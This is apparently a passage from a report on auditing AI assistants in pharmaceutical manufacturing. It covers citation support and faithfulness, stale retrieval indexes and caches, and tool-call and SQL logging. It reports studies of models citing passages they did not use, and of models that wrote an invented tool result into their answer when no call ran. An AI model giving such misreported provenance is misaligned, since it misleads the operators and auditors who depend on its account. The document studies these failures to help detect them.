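A program can also attach the citation. The model copies out the sentence that supports its answer, and the program searches the passages for those words and records where they occur. If the model invented the quotation, the program finds no match. Some suppliers offer similarly exact references. For example, Anthropic's Citations API returns character positions in the source documents, according to *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). A match proves only that the passage contains the quoted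 words. "Mixing vessels may stand uncleaned for at most 48 hours" would match even if the next line set a 24-hour limit for sticky products.

Another option is to look for sources after the model finishes its answer. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares this with having the model cite sources as it writes, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B. Human judges accepted 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations written during the answer. On a set of factual claims, citations written during the answer were more often correct (94% against 75%) but covered far fewer of the relevant sources (27% against 74%). Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes uses. Wallat and colleagues object that such citations cannot reflect how the model arrived at its answer, because the search for sources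 starts only once the answer is complete.

### Support and faithfulness

The objection depends on the difference between support and faithfulness. A citation has support if the cited passage contains the claim, and it is faithful if the model relied on that passage to produce the claim. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if it meets both conditions, but separating them is useful because they fail in different ways.

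Suppose the base model tends to guess 72 hours for any hold time. In February an operator asks about a mixing vessel, and the assistant answers "72 hours [revision 6]". Revision 6 is in force and sets a limit of 72 hours, so it supports the answer. But the model would have written 72 without any document, so the citation is not faithful. Nobody has a reason to notice until revision 7 changes the limit and the assistant still answers 72 hours.

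A citation can also be faithful without supporting the answer. Suppose revision 7 allows 48 hours in general but only 24 after a sticky product. An operator asks about a vessel that held syrup, and the assistant answers "48 hours [revision 7]". The model took the number from the cited passage but did not apply the exception, so the passage contradicts the answer.

A citation can have both properties and still mislead. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, also considers whether the source is adequate for the intended use. Revision 6 is not adequate on 10 March because it is no longer in force.

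Auditors measure support with two figures. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. Citation recall is the share of all claims needing a citation that have a supporting one. Suppose the assistant makes five claims about cleaning a vessel:

| Claim | Citation | Does the cited passage support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is 48 hours | Revision 7 | Yes |
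| The time runs from the end of the batch | Revision 7 | Yes |
| The limit is 24 hours after a sticky product | Revision 7 | Yes |
| The first rinse uses hot water | Revision 7 | No, it specifies cold water |
| A supervisor can extend the limit | None | – |

Three of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 75%. Three of the five claims have support, so recall is 60%. Deleting the citation for hot water would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 60%, without improving the answer. An auditor therefore needs both figures, though neither measures faithfulness.

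### How often the cited source supports the claim

In an early audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), human raters checked four AI search engines. Citation precision averaged 74.5% and ranged from 63.6% to 89.5% across the engines. Citation recall was 58.7% for Bing Chat and 67.6% for NeevaAI.

Companies that sell legal research tools presented retrieval as a solution to made-up content, and one promised "hallucination-free" citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) tested such tools in a preregistered study. The products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model.

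*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported. If unsupported statements occurred at random, only about a third of three-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), but more than half of all answers were. Unsupported statements therefore probably cluster, and an auditor who finds one should check the rest of that answer closely.

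Checking only that a cited source exists can miss most citation errors. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,863 citations by AI agents working on biomedical research questions. Only 0.7% had invented identifiers, but 15.9% of the real sources did not support the claim. Invented or garbled references also still occur. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that only 49.34% of the model's references on orthopaedic guidelines had entirely correct details. The study counted a typing error the same as a wrong paper and did not check whether the papers supported the advice.

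Research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, also cite real sources for claims those sources don't support. Onweller and colleagues, at the consulting firm PwC, tested 14 models. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% of sources were on topic, but the sources supported only 39% to 77% of the cited facts. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The scoring may explain some of the missing support, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even if the citation was meant to cover less. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found citation accuracy between 40% and 80% across AI search and research systems.

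Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for the step where support gets lost in three open-source research systems, each of which uses one model to search, another to take notes and a third to write the report. Citation recall was 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1%. In the best system, Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the extracts copied word for word from a single document were faulty, compared with 70.8% of the sentences in notes that combined several documents. When the researchers gave the report-writing model the extracts instead of the notes, precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. A drug maker can apply this by giving the answering model the approved wording instead of another model's summary.

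All these figures need some caution, partly because many come from language models acting as judges. The judge in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an earlier version of the medical study, agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time, and Hirsch's method matched human labels on 76% of sentences. Automated audits can also go badly wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) first reported that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers were fabricated, but rereading the reference lists in the papers' source files reduced the figure to about 0.14%.

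None of these studies tested a company's own controlled documents. Answering a question about one hold time from one clear passage should be easier than writing a long report from the open web, and newer models may do better. The drug maker would have to test its own assistant to find out.

### Testing whether the model used the passage

An auditor needs only the claim and the cited text to measure support. Faithfulness is harder to measure because it concerns how the model produced the answer, so the auditor has to change the input and see what happens to the output.

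A passage-removal test starts from the recorded input. The auditor deletes one passage, runs the model again and compares the answers. If "48 hours" becomes "72 hours" without revision 7, the original answer depended on revision 7. Testing each of ten passages takes eleven runs, including one with all ten in place. Faizan and Alharthi score each passage as follows:

influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in its citations

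The change in words is the fraction of the distinct words in the two answers that appear in only one of them. It can be small when the answers give different hold times and large when they give the same one, so an auditor should compare the hold times themselves. "A vessel may stand uncleaned for 48 hours" and the same sentence with 72 share seven of nine distinct words, so the change is only 0.22. "The limit is two days" shares no words with the first sentence, so the change is 1, although the limit is the same.

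Passages that score above a threshold count as influential. The most useful results are cited passages that had little influence and uncited passages that had a lot of it. In one example, Faizan and Alharthi found one weakly influential cited passage and seven influential uncited ones. The seven are less striking because they set the threshold at about the median score for each question, so roughly half the passages count as influential in any answer.

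A variant in *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) keeps the original answer fixed and measures how much less likely it becomes without the document. This avoids generating new answers, but it requires the model's token probabilities, which suppliers of commercial models often withhold.

A removal test also needs a control, because a model can give different answers to the same input. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes an experiment that reran prompts both unchanged and with one news article removed. Across 1,303 removals, changes in the model's forecast correlated only weakly with changes in its written reasoning (0.215). An auditor therefore can't replace the test by asking the model which article mattered.

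Even a careful removal test can miss reliance on a passage. The answer may stay the same because other copies of the fact remain, as with leave-one-out retraining, or because the model used the passage when it was available and falls back on its weights when it is gone. Abbas and colleagues tested how well removing one passage at a time distinguishes claims that came from the model's weights from those that came from the passages. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.54 and 0.67. An auditor can remove all the copies together, but if the fact is also in the model's weights, removal still can't show whether the model used the passages.

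Abbas and colleagues made their own labels by changing the value instead of deleting the passage. For the drug maker, this would mean replacing 48 with 40 in every passage and asking again. An answer of 40 would show that the assistant used the documents, and 48 that it used its weights. The replacement has to be thorough and plausible. When the researchers forgot to change passage titles, the measured share of claims from memory roughly doubled. With Qwen2.5-7B, that share was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3% when it was at least 120 years off, so an absurd number would overstate how much the assistant relies on memory.

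In the four largest models tested, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, so a citation is almost no evidence that a claim came from the cited document. Whether the model could produce the value without any documents mattered more. Qwen2.5-7B drew 13.2% of its claims from memory when it could, compared with 2.9% when it could not. The risk of answers from memory should therefore be low for confidential hold times, unless the company has also fine-tuned the model on revision 6, giving it a competing number.

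Other researchers test the citation instead of the answer. Wallat and colleagues copied a few words of the model's answer into a passage unrelated to the claim, then ran the model again. Command R+ cited the altered passage for those words in 12% of cases when the passage was random, and in 57% when it was relevant to the question but had not been cited before.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with better controls. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. When they added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in its input. The same switch occurred for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets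 and 3% on a set of web texts. Wallat and colleagues had reported 57%, but they left out reruns in which the original words did not reappear, which explains only part of the difference.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may simply have followed the instruction to cite a passage that contains its claim, since the cartoon summary did contain the words after the change. Even so, the citation moved while the answer and its real evidence stayed the same. Layout can also affect citations. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), changing only the line breaks and list markers in 113 texts shifted citation credit by 6.7 percentage points.

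Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined how Llama 3.1 8B decides whether to cite a document. They asked it the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which changed the decision. The model relied heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. Its internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences on the decision. This suggests that the model decides whether to cite partly in parallel with producing its answer, though the study covered only one model and did not map how the model produced its answers.

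### Is a checkable passage enough?

Researchers disagree about how much this matters to someone who has to verify an answer. On one view, an auditor only needs a passage that anyone can check. Saxena's recommendation to add citations afterwards fits this view, and so does *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), which calls for a link from every key claim to specific evidence. If the operator reads 48 hours, and the cited revision 7 is in force and sets that limit, the instruction was right. Regulated companies treat people in much the same way. An inspector checks whether an operator followed the procedure, not whether the operator looked up the limit or remembered it. Two people can also check independently whether a passage supports an answer, while tests of faithfulness need access to the system and give uncertain results.

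The opposing view is that a supported but unfaithful citation hides the cause of the next error. Khan and Bhuyan write, "The audit passes and the provenance is still wrong." Van Dort and Heuss conclude that auditors also have to examine the computation behind the output. In the February example, the citation to revision 6 passes every check of support, so auditors get no warning that the assistant will ignore revision 7. When the assistant answers 72 on 10 March and cites revision 7, staff may assume that it misread the passage and spend a week rewording the procedure, which doesn't change the number in the weights. The comparison with operators supports this view too, since companies retrain operators when a limit changes.

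Both sides have a point, because they are concerned with different tasks. To judge a particular answer, it is enough to know whether the cited source supports it. If the assistant gives 72 hours and cites revision 7, a reader who opens revision 7 will see the contradiction, but companies can't assume that anyone will open it. Some software could help, but the standard program that Abbas and colleagues used to judge support did no better than chance at spotting claims from memory, even though the cited passages contained a different value. In the same experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the answer's number for 96.5% of the claims from the passages and for none of the 35 from memory. A rule that withholds any answer whose number is missing from the cited passage would have caught all 35. The drug maker could easily add such a rule, although it would miss an error if the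 cited passage gave the same number for a different vessel.

To predict how the assistant will answer after the next revision, the company needs to test faithfulness. It can do this in advance on a test copy of the index by changing 48 to 40 in the cleaning procedure and all its copies, then asking the question in many different wordings. If some answers are still 48, the assistant is drawing on its weights or on an unlisted copy, and replacing the procedure will not be enough to correct it.

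## What if the retrieved documents are outdated or wrong?

People call retrieval correctable because replacing a document is much easier than changing a model's weights. But the assistant reads passages that a program copied from the approved document into an index, and it often reuses answers to earlier questions. Staff therefore have to remove the 72 from every place where the software keeps it.

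### Withdrawing revision 6

Suppose staff replace revision 6 of the cleaning procedure with revision 7 at 06:00 on 1 March, when revision 7 takes effect. A program updates the index every night at 02:00, removing old passages and adding new ones. To save computing, the assistant also stores each answer for seven days and reuses it when someone asks a similar question, a technique called semantic caching.

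| Time | Event | What operators get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 06:00 | Revision 7 replaces revision 6 in the document system | 72, because the index still holds revision 6 |
| 2 March, 01:50 | An operator asks about the limit, and the software stores the answer | 72 |
| 2 March, 02:00 | The nightly update loads revision 7 | 48 for new questions, 72 for questions similar to the stored one |
| 9 March, 01:50 | The stored answer expires | 48 |

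The wrong answer lasts almost eight days, which is the longest wait for an index update plus the storage time. That doesn't explain the 72 on 10 March, but some systems also store the passages that a search found. If this one keeps them for seven days too, an operator who words the question differently at 01:40 on 9 March still gets an answer based on revision 6, and the software stores that answer until 16 March. The longest possible delay is then 15 days.

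The company can close most of this gap by loading revision 7 when managers approve it on 20 February, labeled with its effective date, and having the search ignore it until that date. It also has to delete the stored answers and passages on 1 March. If the software records which passages each answer came from, it can delete only those based on revision 6. Otherwise staff can clear everything, which takes some extra computing.

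Research on stored answers mostly concerns web pages, where nobody announces a change. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, estimated the risk that a stored answer is out of date and reused the answer only if the risk was at most 10%. For company and policy facts, they fitted a half-life of 16 days. The simpler version of their method gives an answer that is t days old this risk:

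risk = 1 − 2^(−1.5 × t ÷ 16)

The risk reaches 10% after about 39 hours and 37% after seven days. In a test on web questions after 24 hours, a common method with fixed storage times reused results whose pages had changed in 14.9% of cases. The best version of the new method did so in 0.1% of cases and saved more searches. Only about a third of the changes affected the answer. A drug maker needs such estimates less, because its document system records exactly when a procedure changes and can trigger the deletion.

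Reusing stored answers is also risky because similar questions can concern different vessels. Mansoor and colleagues collected 20 pairs of closely worded questions about different things. A system that matched questions by similarity alone would have reused the answer in all 20 cases. Adding a check on names prevented this in 15 of them.

Deleting a passage from an index often only hides it. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 entries from ChromaDB, a common database for embeddings. Queries no longer returned them, but all 500 embeddings were still on disk, and the researchers could partly reconstruct the original text. They also tested a type of index in another product, FAISS, that had no delete function, so the surrounding software has to filter the results or rebuild the index. *VectorMaton* (2026) notes that hidden entries keep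 taking up space and may slow searches slightly.

Like traces left in a model's weights, a hidden copy of revision 6 does harm only if it comes back into use. Restoring a backup could bring it back, so staff should check the index after a restore. They also need evidence of the deletion. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the embeddings, destroying the key on deletion and producing a signed record of the deletion.

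### Finding the copies

After these steps, the 72-hour limit still appears in 31 slides, templates and emails, if the index includes them. Staff can at least search an index, which they can't do with a model's weights. They can look for "72 hours", "72 h" and "three days", then enter the sentence from revision 6 as a query and read the few hundred closest passages. A scanned summary sheet will turn up only if software has extracted its text.

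Other approved procedures may repeat the limit. If the production scheduling procedure tells planners to book cleaning within 72 hours, its owner has to revise it through change control, which could take weeks. Until then, staff can keep that passage out of the index.

A simpler policy is to index only controlled documents and leave out slides and emails. The assistant could not then answer some questions, such as where to find spare gaskets, if the answer is only in an old email. This seems a reasonable trade-off for limits that operators act on.

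### Why a search can prefer the older text

If both revisions are in the index, the search may rank the wrong one first. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the documentation of the program library PyTorch. The researchers asked about a setting in version 2.0, which didn't have that setting yet. The pages for versions 2.1 to 2.5, which describe it, ranked highest, and the page for 2.0 ranked last of seven.

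The problem is worse when a company changes a rule through an amendment. Suppose the drug maker had left revision 6 in place and issued a notice reading "In section 5.3, replace 72 with 48". The notice mentions neither vessels nor cleaning, so an operator's question would barely match it. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) describes a construction project whose required concrete grade depended on documents from 2020, 2022 and 2024. A search returned all three but didn't show that the latest one overrode the others.

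*Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) measured how often search misses a later document. One test paired 500 drug labels with recall notices and used questions about whether the drug for a certain illness was still approved, without naming the drug. Search by embeddings placed the right recall notice in its top five results for 6.4% of the questions, and word search did so for 0.4%. A two-step search, which found the label first and then looked up notices filed under the same drug, succeeded for 77.4%. A recall of faulty lots doesn't normally cancel a drug's approval, so these figures measure only whether the search found the notice. The two-step search also relied on existing links between labels and notices, which a company would have to create for its own documents.

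The missing document can change the answer. Bacellar also asked GPT-4o-mini about 159 software security flaws, all with a published fix. The model wrongly stated that there was no fix in 39% of cases with ordinary embedding search and in 16.4% with the two-step search.

Word search did much better on US Supreme Court decisions, finding the later ruling for 89.3% of the questions, because a court names the case it overrules. The drug maker could likewise repeat the subject in each amendment: "Cleaning procedure, mixing vessels: the maximum time a vessel may stand uncleaned is now 48 hours, not 72."

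### What models do when passages disagree

If both revisions of a document reach the model's input, the model has to choose between them. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. The prompt gave the current date and the date each passage was last changed, and told the model to prefer the latest information. Every input contained the current passage and two irrelevant ones. The table shows the effect of adding one outdated passage. In the remaining cases, the model expressed uncertainty.

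| Model | Correct, without outdated passage | Correct, with it | Wrong, without it | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 80.8% | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 68.5% | 4.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

The order of the passages also mattered, but its effect differed between models. With only the current and the outdated passage in the input, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.1% of questions correctly when the newer passage came first and 75.1% when the older one did. Qwen2.5 7B did better with the older passage first (70.0% against 42.1%). Engineers should therefore retest the passage order when they switch models.

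Newer models may handle such conflicts better, but tests that use public facts are also easier. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a model may settle a conflict from its general knowledge. A model can't do that when the conflict is about one company's hold times.

Models also sometimes present an old and a new figure as a disagreement. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, collected web sources for 458 questions, and experts labeled the kind of conflict among them. When a source was outdated or false, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded appropriately in 74.2% of cases, and in 80.3% when the prompt named the kind of conflict. A common mistake was to hedge, for instance by giving two figures for the number of visitors to the International Space Station although one was older. "Sources give 48 or 72 hours" is a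 poor answer, but an operator who reads it will probably ask a supervisor, whereas a confident "72 hours" gives the operator no reason to ask.

The number of documents supporting an answer may also influence the model. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) gave models 500 ambiguous questions with a mixture of valid, false and irrelevant documents. The best existing method they tried with Llama 3.3 70B got 32.6% of answers exactly right, and results worsened as support for the different answers became more uneven. These questions were harder than one about a hold time, since many had several right answers, but the drug maker's documents are also uneven, with one giving the new limit and dozens giving the old one.

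Dates help only if they are the right ones. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) added made-up publication dates to passages and asked seven models to rank them. All seven ranked passages higher when they had newer dates, although the content had not changed. If a trainer corrects a typo in an old slide on 5 March, the file's date is later than that of revision 7, and a model that prefers recent text may choose the slide's 72. The index should therefore use the effective date from the document system, not the date someone last saved the file.

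Giving newer documents more weight in the search isn't enough either. Ouyang and colleagues found that, without date weighting, the top five results included an outdated document for 88.4% of questions and a current one for 87.1%. Date weighting reduced the share of questions with an outdated document to 49.5%, but it also reduced the share with a current one to 70.2%.

### Withdrawn research papers

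Retracted scientific articles resemble revision 6. After a journal retracts an article, copies and summaries stay in circulation, usually without mentioning the retraction. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without internet access about 161 prominent retracted articles. Depending on the model, 82% to 88% of the answers wrongly stated that the article had not been retracted.

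Access to current sources doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) asked nine AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, answered all five correctly for eight articles, while three tools sold specifically for research did so for none. The researchers suggest that some of these tools may rely on databases that their makers don't regularly update with retractions.

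*AI misuse of retracted literature* reports that 74 of ChatGPT's 93 answers on stem-cell research drew on retracted articles, compared with 53 for Grok 3 and one for DeepSeek. DeepSeek wasn't necessarily better at screening out retracted articles, since ChatGPT was also the best at finding the article behind each question. All three systems needed an up-to-date list of withdrawn articles. A drug maker already has such a list in its document system, but it has to connect the retrieval index to that list.

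### Search that takes account of versions

Once each passage has a version label, the search can exclude the wrong versions before it ranks anything. Stuhlmann and colleagues tested this on 869 questions about 882 versions of software documents. With GPT-5.4 mini writing the answers, ordinary retrieval got 40.5% right. Retrieval that first identified the relevant document and version, then searched only the matching passages, got 85.5% right.

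Their full system, VersionRAG, reached 94.4%. It also compares each version with the next in advance and stores the differences, which raised its accuracy on questions about changes that no document states from 59% to 86%. An auditor might ask such a question, for example when the limit changed from 72 to 48, although a good revision history would already contain the answer. On questions about five amended UK laws, ordinary retrieval answered 24.5% correctly and VersionRAG 74.8%.

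Unlike a question about version 15.14.0 of a program, an operator's question about how long a vessel may wait doesn't name a version, so the software has to add "in the revision in force today" to the question.

*Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that answers questions from about 73,000 official documents in China, many of them nearly identical notices from different cities. When a document arrives, software extracts its issuer, dates, region and the documents it replaces, and people check the result. The search then discards documents that are out of force or don't apply. On 200 questions, the system scored 97.7 out of 100, compared with 88.1 for Google's Gemini File Search with no version rules added.

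The company that sells the system ran this comparison, and the two systems also used different models and indexes, so the version rules may account for only part of the gap. But seven of Gemini's wrong answers had citations, which would worry an auditor. One gave a district's allowance for new doctoral graduates as 80,000 yuan instead of 200,000.

A strict filter can also cause errors. If someone enters 2027 instead of 2026 as the effective year of revision 7, the filter hides the right document. The Chinese system therefore excludes documents only when its confidence in the extracted data is high, loosens its filters one at a time if it finds too little, and gives no answer if that fails. A drug maker can avoid most of this guesswork by copying the fields directly from its document system. It should not let the software loosen the filter on effective dates, because giving a withdrawn limit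 is worse than giving no answer.

### Who can change the index

Someone can also change the collection without permission, by accident or on purpose. If a person changes the figure in the indexed passage to 96 hours, revision 7 stays correct in the document system, and its signatures and history show nothing unusual. The assistant may then answer 96 and cite revision 7. Anyone with write access to the index can therefore, in effect, change the instruction that operators follow.

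The company should control write access to the index at least as strictly as access to the procedures. Ideally, only the update program can write to the index, and it takes text only from the approved documents. Anyone who can save files in a folder that the program reads effectively has write access, even if they don't know the index exists. The same controls should cover the stored answers and the date and status fields, since a false end date can have the same effect as deleting revision 7. Each night, another program can compare the indexed passages with the approved documents and report any differences to the quality unit.

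### The six tests applied to an index

A typical index, built by pointing a program at a shared folder, does poorly on the six tests for a store of knowledge. The table shows what it usually holds and what engineers have to add.

| Test | What a typical index holds | What engineers have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A file name | The responsible department, copied from the document system |
| Approval | Nothing, since it accepts any file in the folder | An approval field, and a rule that keeps unapproved text out |
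| Version | The text found at the last update | The revision number and a hash of the source file on every passage |
| Effective date | The date when someone last saved the file | Start and end dates, and a filter that applies them before ranking |
| Withdrawal | Removal at the next update, if the old file has left the folder | Deletion of stored answers, a list of copies and a separate archive |
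| Record of change | A technical log of each update, at most | A protected log of every passage added or removed, with the time, reason and person responsible |

A regulated company already keeps most of this information for its controlled documents, so the work is mostly copying it into the index. Many indexing programs let engineers attach it to each passage, but someone has to decide to do so.

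The tests depend on what the index contained on a particular past date, but an ordinary index holds only its present contents. If the auditor investigates on 20 March, the nightly update has run ten times since the operator's question on 10 March. The company can keep a copy of each night's index. For 100,000 passages of about 7 kilobytes each, including the embeddings, this takes 0.7 gigabytes a night, or about 256 gigabytes a year. It can also store only the changes, which takes far less space, and use them to rebuild the index as it stood on 10 March.

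## What trail does a tool call leave?

In a tool call, the assistant queries the manufacturing database when the operator asks, rather than relying on a nightly copy, so the value is as current as the record. The call also produces a written request and result, which an auditor can read. The weak points are the steps where the model writes text.

### One call, step by step

Suppose the operator asks, "How long can the antacid vessel wait?", and the hold-time lookup is one of a dozen tools the model can call.

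| Step | What happens | Exact or generated |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tool | The model names the hold-time lookup, names another tool, or answers without one | Generated |
| Arguments | The model fills in the vessel number, MV-12 | Generated |
| Dispatch | The surrounding software checks the format and sends the request | Exact |
| Query | A program reads the record for MV-12 in the database | Exact, while the record stays the same |
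| Return | The software adds "48 h" to the model's input | Exact |
| Answer | The model writes "The vessel may stand uncleaned for 48 hours" | Generated |

An auditor can repeat an exact step later because the same input always gives the same output, but a generated step may give a different output. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) reports sending identical prompts to several models twice. Depending on the model, the database query changed for 3.5% to 38.9% of the repeated questions, though its correctness changed much less often. The auditor therefore needs a log from 10 March to find out which vessel number the model filled in that day.

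The log has to come from the software that ran the lookup, because the model's text can mention a call that never happened. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 wrong runs by commercial models in which no tool ran. In 462 of them, the model wrote a request and a final answer in the same response. The surrounding software prioritized the final answer and ended the run without sending the request, so the answer contained the result the model predicted.

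### Three ways to design the lookup

Developers can leave more or less of this work to the model. In a free query, the model writes its own request in SQL, the standard language for querying databases:

`SELECT max_hours FROM hold_limits WHERE vessel = 'MV-12'`

If the table keeps withdrawn limits next to current ones, this query returns both 72 and 48, because it has no condition on the date. If the system uses an approved query instead, database staff write the SQL once, including that condition, and the quality unit signs it like any other controlled document. The model supplies only the vessel number. If the answer also follows a fixed sentence, software writes it: "Vessel MV-12 may stand uncleaned for at most 48 hours (cleaning procedure, revision 7, in force since 1 March)."

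| Design | What the model writes | What an auditor can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free query | The query and the answer | The query, by reading it and running it again, and whether the answer repeats the result | A query that runs but asks for the wrong thing, or a misreported result |
| Approved query | The choice of query, the vessel number and the answer | The query's approval and version, the vessel number, and whether the answer repeats the result | The wrong query, the wrong vessel or a misreported result |
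| Fixed sentence | The choice of query and the vessel number | The query's approval and version, the vessel number, and the approved wording | The wrong query or the wrong vessel |

Auditing a free query takes someone who reads SQL and knows the database, and that person has to judge each new query separately. With the fixed sentence, the operator reads wording that the quality unit has approved, which can include the exception for sticky products. This solves a problem that retrieval leaves open, but the fixed sentence only covers questions that somebody foresaw.

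### How often models write the wrong query

Researchers test free queries by giving a system a database and a question, then comparing its result with the result of a reference query. On the widely used benchmark BIRD, Google's Gemini-SQL2 leads with 80.04%, according to The Decoder. The score BIRD lists for data engineers and database students is 92.96%. The databases in XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* come from real businesses and often have more than 1,000 columns. The top score on Spider 2.0's leaderboard for the Snowflake database system is 90.31%. Three systems on that leaderboard use Claude 4 Sonnet, and they scored 25.78%, 38.39% and 61.43%, so the software around a model can matter a great deal.

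The text-to-SQL benchmarks BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow have both contained many faulty questions and reference answers. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of 498 BIRD questions and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with published reference queries. One reference query for "grades 1 through 12" also counted kindergarten, and another swapped latitude and longitude. When Jin and Zhu corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 systems, one system's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to joint first. The old and new rankings were only weakly correlated (0.32). Spider's maintainers updated their reference queries in October 2025, after the version that Jin and Zhu checked, so current Spider scores may be more reliable.

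The scoring method also causes errors. *DRL* (2026) notes that a wrong query passes if it happens to return the right result on the test data, while a correct query fails if it returns an extra column. A company should therefore test its assistant on its own database, with answers its staff have checked.

Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to how a system will do in service. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, had AI agents build query-writing systems for a real customer inside a large company. Across eight attempts, the customer's database software rejected between 5% and 23% of the queries for 100 production questions, compared with 6% for a system that a human engineer built. It rejected 13% of the queries from the attempt with the highest score on the BIRD benchmark.

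A rejected query produces a visible error, but a wrong query that runs normally looks like any other call in the log. In the study of on-premises models, 640 of the 672 wrong queries that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B still wrote after a round of self-correction ran normally and returned a wrong result.

A query can also be correct for only one reading of the question. If a manager asks for the average wait before cleaning, the model can average over all batches, or find each vessel's average and then average those. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) calls it a silent choice when a model picks one reading without telling the user. In its opening example, two of the four recent models it tested mentioned the choice, and only Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave both results. An auditor who looks only for faulty SQL won't notice a silent choice, because the SQL is fine.

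According to the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), queries are most often wrong because models link the user's words to the wrong columns or put values in the wrong fields. Written definitions help. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) gave three models a document explaining the business terms behind a database, and accuracy rose from between 45.5% and 50.5% to about 68% for all three. Both researchers work for Cube, whose code the study uses, so independent results would carry more weight.

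*What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial check, although two of the four researchers work for a data company. The researchers studied a system that had reached 94.15% on Spider 2.0-Snow by February 2026. It includes a translator that turns business terms into SQL, and the model sees the real column names only in the translator's output. Replacing the translator with a plain list of which column holds which term improved results in all eight settings, significantly in six. When the researchers renamed every column with a meaningless code, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on only 22.2% of tasks without the translator or the list. A drug maker with cryptic column names should therefore write such a list, and can control it like any other document.

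### Filling in an approved query

Questions about hold times recur, so approved queries suit them. In *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions*, Jivani, Maheshwari and Sarawagi (2025) turned past questions and their expert-written SQL into templates with blanks for names and numbers. A matching program picks the template, and the model may fill in only the blanks. On recurring questions, accuracy rose to almost 90%, from about 60% when the model saw similar examples but wrote the whole query. The matching program decided correctly about 91% of the time. When it picks the wrong template, the query is always wrong because the model cannot change the template.

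Models also make mistakes in a tool call's arguments, the values they fill in. In *Agent Seer* (2026), software that wrote test scenarios from tool specifications chose the right tool in 77% of its records but got every argument right in only 42%. Names and formats were usually correct, but exact values were not, particularly for optional settings with unclear meanings. *Taxi* (2026) found far lower error rates in agents that search program code for security flaws, which used wrong arguments in 7.0 to 19.3 of every 1,000 steps, depending on the model. The two papers' figures aren't directly comparable, since most steps in a code search are simple.

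A hold-time lookup needs only one value, and the model doesn't have to supply it. If the operator scans the barcode on the vessel, the software can put the number into the query. The argument is then exact, because the model doesn't have to generate it by interpreting "the antacid vessel".

### Skipped lookups and invented results

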